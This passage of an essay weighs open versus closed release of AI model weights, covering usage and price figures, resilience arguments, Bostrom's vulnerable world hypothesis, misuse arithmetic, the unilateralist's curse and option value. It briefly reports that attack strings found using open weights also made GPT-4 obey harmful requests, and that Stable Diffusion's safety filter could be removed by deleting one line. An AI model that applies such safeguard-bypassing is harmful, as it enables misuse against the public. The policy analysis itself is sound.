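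Restriction costs most where nobody foresaw the use. A company can offer a discount to a hospital that explains what it wants to do, but not to someone who has yet to think of the idea. Suppose a thousand groups each have a 1% chance of finding a valuable new use. If all of them have access, we can expect about ten discoveries. If the owner admits only the fifty most promising groups, and they are four times as likely to succeed as the average, we can expect two. Real users do surprise people. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use and found that creative role-play was unusually popular, although many people assume that work tasks dominate. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

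This is a strong argument for wide access but a weaker one for publishing weights. A closed model that anybody could rent cheaply would let all thousand groups try their ideas. Brookings argues that open models let anyone build a "harness", the software that adapts a model to a particular job, while a closed developer will build only a few. But outside companies build harnesses for closed models too, although the model's owner can end their access. Open weights matter when an invention requires changing the model itself, when the invention has to work without the owner's permission, or when competition between hosts is needed to keep the price near the cost of running the model.

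The theory also has two awkward implications for supporters of open release. First, a price that covers only the running cost leaves nothing to pay for training, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were as concerned about the maker's incentives as about the users'. Second, a thousand groups searching for uses that nobody foresaw may also find harmful ones, so misuse is easy to underestimate for the same reason the benefits of wide access are.

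### What the figures on price and use show

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tries to estimate the value of open models. It uses daily data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. On average, open models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones and scored about 90% as high on a test of difficult science questions. Even so, open models handled only 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue.

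For each closed model, Nagle and Yue then looked for an open model that was cheaper and did better on a benchmark, and simulated moving all the closed model's use to it. Spending fell by about 71%. They estimated the whole market at $35.1 billion in 2025, so the same change across it would have saved customers $24.8 billion. Under other assumptions, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. They also estimated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed.

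The smaller figure is the better guide to what open models had saved people by then. The larger one is right only if customers who paid six times as much got nothing extra for it. Nagle and Yue warn that benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, and that a company may have to rebuild its systems to change models. Some customers may not know about the alternatives. Customers could also have gotten part of the saving without open models, by moving to newer and cheaper closed ones.

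Most of the $24.8 billion saving is a transfer from sellers to customers, so the full figure should not be counted as a net benefit. If a bank pays £1 million less for the same AI service, the supplier receives £1 million less. Society gains only if the service uses fewer resources or the lower price makes new uses worthwhile. However, Nagle and Yue leave out fine-tuned models and the knowledge that others gain from open releases, which they think could be worth more than the direct savings.

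*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and checked many of its findings against records from Microsoft's cloud service. It found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test results. By comparing companies that offer the same model, it also estimated that a 1% price cut raised use of a company's offering by slightly more than 1% in the short run. Some of that increase probably came from customers switching companies, so total use would have grown by less. The economic theory predicts a surge of new uses, though not within months, and these data do not yet show one.

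More recent figures show much more use of open models, but the share depends on who is counted. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, open models had 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier. The underlying survey covered 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news account. On a service run by the software company Vercel, open models' share of tokens rose from 13% in April 2026 to 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

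| Source | Who is counted | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter customers, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter customers, late 2025 | about a third | not given |
| Menlo Ventures | American businesses, September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| TechCentral.ie | Vercel customers, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

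OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who like to switch between models, so their customers probably favor open models more than most businesses do. All of the figures miss some use on people's own machines, so the true open share could be higher. Aubakirova and colleagues thought open models' share of the market had settled at roughly 30%, but Vercel's figures suggest that this was premature, at least for customers who can switch easily.

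The savings matter most to heavy users. The American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. The company aims to reach 70% within a year. Average prices are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to Menlo's report as cited by 观察者网. At those prices, AT&T's full workload would cost about $2.1 million a year on open models and $11.5 million on closed ones. The saving is useful but small for a company of AT&T's size, while a start-up with thin margins might depend on a saving of the same proportion.

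Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla gives open models much of the credit because releases by Meta and DeepSeek in 2024 forced competitors to cut their prices. Better chips and more efficient software also lowered costs, so it is hard to say how much prices would have fallen anyway. If competition from open models did cause much of the fall, people who use only closed models have benefited too, and Nagle and Yue's small figure for realised savings leaves out that benefit.

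Low prices may not last. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the prices of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level. Mozilla records this as the first increase in an open model's list price. Other companies can keep offering models DeepSeek has already published, but they can't require it to publish new ones.

All these figures cover less than four years. They may greatly understate the long-run benefit, as an early survey of electric motors in factories might have. They also don't measure the risk of rare disasters, since a price series would look the same whether the world is safe or has just been lucky so far.

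### What people can do only with the weights

Some of the clearest benefits go to people whom companies had little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

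Large companies want control for other reasons. AT&T fine-tunes open models on its own data and says they match or beat closed alternatives on particular tasks. Infostart reports that Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat service on open models and never sends customer data to outside closed ones. Some machines also can't wait for a distant server, according to Brookings. For a rescue drone, a delay of a few tens of milliseconds may be too long.

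Researchers often need the weights as well. With a copy of a model, they can calculate the probability it gives to each possible next word, examine its internals and change its training. They can also rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may update or retire a closed one. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own.

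Open models can also make research much cheaper. BlendSQL is a system that uses a language model to answer questions about a database. Its developers' paper, *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), reports that another team spent $2,988.32 on average to evaluate a different system, while an equivalent workload cost $6.96 with BlendSQL and a small open model. Openness accounts for only part of the difference, because the software and the size of the model also changed. Running a model locally also takes equipment and skill, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) acknowledges that this can keep some researchers from doing it.

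So far, few businesses modify open models. 观察者网 reports from Menlo's survey that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those relied on an outside partner. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers mentioned the cost of computing, security worries and maintenance more often than poor performance. A cheap closed model would therefore currently give most businesses most of the benefit. But the few who modify models can serve many others. The American company Cursor built its programming tool on a Chinese open model, so programmers who have never downloaded any weights benefit from that release.

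The examples also differ in how capable the model has to be. A model that recognises diseased leaves on a phone is far less capable than Kimi K3, and nobody proposes to ban it. Demirer and colleagues found that demand is not concentrated at the frontier, among the most capable models. Programmers use models close to the frontier, but people mostly use much weaker ones for translation and role-play. A policy that withheld only the few most dangerous models could therefore keep most of today's benefits.

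AI Frontiers replies that open models have to keep up with closed ones because the most valuable applications may need the best models. The past year partly supports this. RedMonk dates a turning point to November 2025, when new closed models became massively more useful than their predecessors, and argues that open models have since reached that level. A limit set in early 2025, based on the capabilities people seemed to need then, would have been too low. But a rule that kept open models some way behind closed ones would only have delayed the new uses, and people who didn't need the weights could have used a closed model in the meantime. The loss from such a rule is therefore limited to what the delay means for people who need the weights, which is much less than the total value of the technology.

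### Who profits and who pays

Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in the outcome. Artzi points out that Nvidia, which sells chips, benefits when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. IBM can sell consulting to companies that use its open models, while Alibaba and Google hope that theirs will bring customers to their cloud services. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap open alternatives threaten that business. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur whom CSET quotes, accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments would require licences and hold back open competitors.

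The research has links to the same companies. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, and Aubakirova works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both organisations signed the July letter, as did Mozilla. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. Several of Demirer's co-authors work for Microsoft or Amazon. Artzi also works for Google DeepMind and therefore avoids discussing Google.

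These interests are a reason to check the figures, but they do not show that anyone is wrong. Nagle and Yue, one of whom is affiliated with a supporter of open models, found that open models brought in about 4% of revenue. Menlo, an investor in the leading closed developer, found that open models accounted for 4% of spending a year later among a different group of customers. Because the two sources have opposite interests, their agreement makes the figure more believable.

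It is harder to say who will keep paying for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a leading model takes expensive hardware and a lot of electricity. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Closed developers can recover the cost from customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that every dollar spent on developing models in 2026 is generating $1.70 in revenue, and that the leading closed developers receive 69% of what businesses spend on using AI.

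Companies that publish weights usually rely on other income, investors or government support. According to RedMonk, China supports its developers through measures such as an $8 billion national investment fund. Support for open release can weaken or end. Meta moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot released K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor. People who have built on an open model keep their copy but may not get an open successor.

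Artzi observes that if open developers depend on distilling closed models, they are largely relying on work that closed developers paid for. CSET also objects that free models could reduce the revenue that funds expensive research. If every customer had made the switch that Nagle and Yue simulated, closed developers would have lost about $25 billion and might have trained fewer or weaker models. That is a drawback of open release for anyone who wants AI to advance quickly, but it might be an advantage for someone who agrees with Ord that faster progress may bring the end of humanity closer.

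### Resilience and defensive technology

The most developed alternative to restriction is to make society better at withstanding misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change the world over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. New methods may appear quickly, but it takes time to turn them into products and for organisations to change how they work. Hospitals and banks are especially slow to adopt them because mistakes there can do serious harm.

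Narayanan and Kapoor think a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse, because it lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff could come from its personnel department or from a thief who wants their passwords. A mail filter can check the sender's address and the link in the message, so it has a better chance of telling the two apart. AI Frontiers extends the idea to banks that block suspicious payments and to companies that control the sale of fertiliser or synthetic DNA. Such defences work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none.

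Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. It aims to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to speed up recovery. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have capable models. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few developers, whose failures would affect everyone. Resilience still needs government action, such as rules on reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and money for defenders.

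Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" is short for acceleration. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier, such as air filters that stop infections, faster vaccines and software that is hard to break into. He argues that easy defence lets people live safely without a powerful authority watching everyone, which they are more likely to accept for protection when attack is easy.

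Buterin's proposal is a form of differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous capability will appear in 2030 and a defence against it in 2035, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between them. The total risk is about 4.9%. If all technology arrives two years earlier, the gap is still five years and the risk is the same. If only the defence arrives three years earlier, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to about 2%.

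Differential development fits less well with open weights than its supporters sometimes suggest. An air filter helps only the defender, but a general-purpose model can help both sides, and nobody can publish its weights to defenders alone. A developer of a closed model can give defenders early access, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. Open release fits differential development only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, which is an empirical question. Buterin does not rely on openness alone, and in a follow-up essay in January 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Because this would restrict hardware, it could slow even people who already have the weights.

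The resilience position also depends on timing. If organisations take years to adopt AI, hospitals and water companies will take years to adopt AI defences too, while a criminal gang can skip formal procurement and use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about sudden economic upheaval than about attacks. A society can learn from some losses to fraud and improve its filters. An engineered pandemic might leave no time for this, so resilience would have to be in place before the first attack.

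## The case for withholding the most dangerous capabilities

Some people who accept most of the case for wide access still doubt that resilience will be enough to handle everything AI might make possible. They want developers to withhold the few capabilities that would let a small group cause a disaster too large to recover from. The best-known argument for this position is about inventions in general, with only a passing mention of AI.

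### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution. A drawn ball can't be put back, because we can't un-invent things.

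To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's scenario, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the secret himself. It would have got out sooner or later, and no government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would then each have destroyed at least one city.

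The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This is far short of extinction, but a 15% death toll would be more than double the combined share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

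Bostrom calls the way the world is organised now the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop every small group from doing something highly illegal. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Under his hypothesis, civilisation might still survive a black ball if it had much stronger policing and global governance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

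### Which vulnerabilities wide access to AI could affect

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The easy bomb is Type-1, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will probably bring it about. The more damage one success does, the less easy it has to be. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success would be enough.

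Wide access to AI is most directly relevant to this type. A model that supplied the expertise attackers lack would enable more people to do great harm, though it is disputed how much current models do this in biology or hacking.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a powerful actor has an incentive to do something devastating, as a nuclear state would if it could safely destroy its rival's weapons by striking first. Bostrom's AI example is a race to build a superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose to someone who takes bigger risks. Such a race could happen even if the public never had access to any model, though publishing weights might make it worse by helping more competitors join.

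A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging. Bostrom's example is an imagined version of global warming several times worse than the real one. AI might create such a vulnerability if each company gains by handing more of its decisions to AI systems, until society can no longer manage without them. Cheap closed models could cause this dependence as easily as open ones.

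The remaining type, Type-0, is an accident that happens even though everyone takes ordinary care. Bostrom uses an American nuclear test in 1954 to show how such a mistake could happen. Scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not contribute. A developer's tests could similarly miss a dangerous ability in a model. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it after discovering the mistake.

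### The arithmetic of access

Suppose a million people have access to a dangerous capability, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. With ten million people, it is over 99.99%. For N people who each have a chance p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

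| People with access | Yearly chance of catastrophe if p is one in a million | Yearly chance if p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

Nobody has measured p. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but this is a judgement about human variety. The calculation is more useful for showing what restricting access can achieve. If p is one in a million, reducing access from ten million people to five million lowers the yearly chance only to 99.3%. Reducing it to 100,000 lowers the yearly chance to 9.5%, which is still about 63% over ten years. So a restriction has to cut access drastically to help much, and even then it may only delay a catastrophe.

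The calculation assumes that people act independently, which is not quite true. If the million people belonged to 100,000 groups of ten, and each group acted as one person with a one-in-a-million chance, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

Uncertainty about the technology itself can make as big a difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model is no use to attackers, and a 10% chance that it gives each of a million people a ten-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that year. Each person's average chance is still one in a million, but the overall chance of a catastrophe is only about 10%, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the model is dangerous and impossible if it isn't. The 63% figure therefore applies to a capability we already know to be dangerous. For a new model, most of the uncertainty is about whether it is dangerous, and testing can reduce that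 uncertainty.

Also, not everyone with access to a model is able to use it. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest open-weight models are hard to run and fine-tune. If only one in a hundred of the million people could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and they were no more likely than the others to want to, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 1%.

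Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave reasons not to rely on this barrier. More people were learning to adapt models, and running one was cheap. They estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that answering a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents. An attacker might need only a few good answers. A capable model can also teach its user some of the missing skills, though it can't provide a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore proposes that developers study likely attackers before publishing a model's weights.

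The attackers' resources also affect how well withholding works. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a withheld model. In its main example, sophisticated attackers, who might steal weights or distil a closed model, take about 1.05 years on average, while defenders such as independent software maintainers take about 1.43 years. After one year, roughly 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute anyway, so an immediate release would make a difference to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a substitute, would gain almost the full capability from a release.

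These rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies in the model is best under some set of them. But the distinction between attackers is useful because withholding works best against opportunists, who would make up most of the million people in the calculation. It would work less well against a state or a rich organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s.

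The calculation also leaves out defence. If defenders stopped 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the yearly chance with a million people would fall from 63% to about 1%, but the chance over fifty years would still be about 39%. The defences would have to block attacks physically or technically, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Wide access might strengthen these defences as well as increase the number of attackers, so changing one number in the formula may change another.

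### The unilateralist's curse

Releases can also go wrong when every developer means well. Suppose ten developers each have a similar model that would be harmful to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one publishes its model, after which nobody can recall the weights.

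Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

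In the mathematical version, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. No one in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

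Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. A developer could ask how likely they are to be right if they are the only one who thinks a release is safe. In one version of the model, a person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Developers could also decide by majority vote. With ten developers, at least six would have to make the same mistake to approve the harmful release, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

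That figure is too optimistic, because developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% whether they voted or acted alone. Shared errors therefore reduce both the extra risk from developers acting alone and the protection that voting provides. Competition makes a harmful release more likely than in the model, because a company may publish for profit even when it doubts that release is safe.

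The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when everyone has a veto, because one mistaken veto can block a good release. If ten authorities all had to approve a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, they would block about 65% of good releases. People who want to prevent reckless releases therefore shouldn't simply require everyone's consent.

An awkward objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. By the same principle, Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably opposed publication. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly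 Good* cites their concession about the historical record to argue against them.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that some recklessness was a useful correction. If people are still too deferential, removing the curse could make things worse. Excessive deference seems unlikely among AI companies, which compete to release new models first. The Ellsberg case is harder, because the result of a vote depends on who votes. A vote on a release that included only developers would exclude both the people who might be harmed and the people who would benefit.

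### What supporters want developers and governments to do

For these reasons, Seger and colleagues argued in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". They added in a footnote that they weren't claiming this about any existing model. They expected that some withheld models could become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

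Some proponents of withholding think the usual case for open-source software carries over poorly to AI. When outsiders find a fault in a program, someone can usually write a fix. A fault in a model takes longer to study and may have no simple fix. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could turn off its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Its developer later removed inappropriate images from the training data instead, so there was less for a filter to block.

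Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4 and other closed models, whose weights the researchers did not have.

The advice to developers is to let testers fine-tune a model before release, since attackers will do so afterwards, and to look for safer ways to provide the same benefits. A developer could release a model in stages, or give researchers and auditors special access. If a model can design both medicines and poisons, a few authorised people could run it and make the medicines available to everyone. Governments would enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

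*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. It also warns that later improvements can give a published model abilities that were not evident in its original tests. A model that legitimately passed those tests could therefore become dangerous after release.

Dario Amodei took a recent version of this position in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, which praised harmless open models and rejected a ban. He called such models a public good because they help businesses, developers and researchers, and cost nothing except the computing power needed to run them. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would only protect American AI companies from competition. It would not stop attacks, he said, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to launch them.

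His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks whether the weights are public is irrelevant to that danger. He proposes controls on chips and distillation mostly to address it. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. To address this second danger, he wants mandatory tests for capable models, both open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous "is something that should emerge from testing".

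Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. He also said that tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. He thinks such cooperation may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

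The same test could still restrict open models more than closed ones. A closed model might pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests and monitors users, while testers of an open model have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Amodei does not say in his statement how much danger would count as a failure, or what should happen to a model that fails. Depending on the threshold, the test could keep most new open models off the market or affect hardly any.

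Amodei has also warned about his own company's models, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, those warnings helped prompt a US ban. This is some evidence against the charge that he is only protecting Anthropic's business. Still, Anthropic would gain if testing were so expensive that only large companies could afford it. Exempting weaker models would reduce that advantage, but a well-funded open competitor might still lose the right to publish its best model.

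### Objections and replies

Many critics object that nobody has shown a black ball exists. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a black ball could always be among those not yet drawn. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety.

That warning goes too far. If the models already published caused a 63% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of going three years without one would have been only about 5%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence that existing models are not that dangerous. Survivorship bias hardly affects this inference, since a disaster that killed 15% of people, Bostrom's threshold, would leave most people alive to record it. But that record is much weaker evidence about a future model with abilities that no published model has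 had. To justify withholding that model, opponents of its release need evidence of what it can do, which the hypothesis alone doesn't provide.

Others object that the safeguards could do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent. Bostrom argues that only near-total surveillance could reliably protect a world in which anyone can cause mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts the authorities. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world output. He accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress for good, which would itself be a lock-in. Bostrom counts his vulnerable world hypothesis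 as one reason to build stronger surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether they would be desirable overall.

Withholding a few capabilities is a much smaller step. Bostrom himself suggests starting with limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a DNA-making machine. Closed models offer a similar compromise, though they reduce privacy by letting the company read people's requests. But once a very dangerous capability is on millions of private computers, the only way to stop people from using it may be to monitor everyone. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to support withholding such a capability, even if they also have reason to distrust the companies that control it.

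The most practical objection is that nobody can divide general knowledge neatly into safe and unsafe parts. Much of what a vaccine designer knows about viruses would also help someone build a weapon. Finding a security flaw is the first step both in fixing it and in exploiting it. Bostrom makes a similar point when he imagines elastic bands between the balls in the urn, so that pulling one out drags others with it. A developer who removes every dangerous ability may ruin the model for legitimate users, but removing too little may leave enough for a skilled attacker to work out the rest.

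Supporters can reply that the division doesn't have to be neat. A model could explain how viruses infect cells but be unable to help with the specific steps that make one more deadly. Skilled people might still work out those steps themselves, but most people could not. If this reduced the number of people capable of causing a catastrophe from a million to 10,000, the yearly chance in the earlier example would fall from 63% to 1%. Tencent and Moonshot are trying something similar by reducing the hacking abilities of new models before release.

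The reply is weaker for open models than for closed ones. If one skilled person restores the missing ability and publishes the modified weights, the other 990,000 people can download them. A company that finds a similar gap in a closed model's safeguards can fix it for every user.

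## The case for waiting: what irreversibility adds to an uncertain decision

A developer who can't tell whether a model is dangerous can postpone publishing its weights until tests or experience make this clearer. Justifying a delay takes less evidence than justifying a decision to withhold a model because it is known to be dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if what the developer would learn is worth more than the benefits people go without in the meantime. Economists worked out how to make this comparison in the 1970s, in work on preserving wild land.

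### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when society should develop a wilderness. If we leave the land alone this year, we can still develop it next year, but we can't restore it if we develop it and then learn how valuable it was. Leaving it wild therefore has an extra value whenever we expect to learn more. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value", often shortened to "option value". It is the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible step, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

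Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights, and we count the effects over two years without discounting. Publication would bring benefits of 10 a year, but it has a 20% chance of also doing harm of 40 a year. The expected harm is 8 a year, so publication is worth 2 a year on average.

If the developer publishes now and nobody can undo it, the expected total is 4. If the developer waits a year and tests in that time show for certain whether the model is harmful, it will publish only a safe model. That gives an 80% chance of a benefit of 10, for an expected total of 8. If the tests reveal nothing, the developer will be as uncertain as before, with only one year of benefits left, and the expected total will be 2. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than publishing now if the tests settle the question, and 2 less if they reveal nothing.

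The option value here is 6, because learning raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this from the value of the information to the decision as a whole, which is only 4 in this example. A developer who expected to learn nothing would have published at once and got 4, so learning raises the value of the best choice from 4 to 8.

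Real tests fall between revealing everything and revealing nothing. If r is the chance that a year of testing would reveal the harm in a harmful model, waiting is worth 2 + 6r, which is better than publishing now if r is above one third. The required chance is much lower if people will use the model for longer, because the delay loses only one year of benefits, while discovering a harm before release avoids it in every later year. Over ten years, immediate publication is worth 20 and waiting a year is worth 9 × (2 + 6r), so waiting is better if r is above about 4%.

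This is why people who care about the long run give option value so much weight. Ten years may be too long a period to calculate over for an ordinary model, though, since better ones soon replace it, as happened to DeepSeek's R1. The longer calculation fits best when the harm would outlast the model, as a lock-in would.

The developer would do better still if it could take the model back. It would publish now, gain 2 in the first year, and withdraw the model if its use proved harmful. The second year would be worth 8, as with successful testing, for a total of 10. Irreversibility therefore lowers the value of publishing now by 6 in this example, and a developer has good reason to look for a form of release that it can undo.

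### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. One of their examples is the use of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to reverse even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

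They ask what a planner who weighs everyone's interests would do. Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

QO and QN are the qualities of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates gO and gN. The sector produces QO with the old technology and αQN with the new one. After a disaster, it also suffers damage of δQN a year while it uses the new technology. The probability that a disaster will ever happen is μ. If there is going to be one, its chance of arriving in any year is λ. The chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology is η. The discount rate is ρ.

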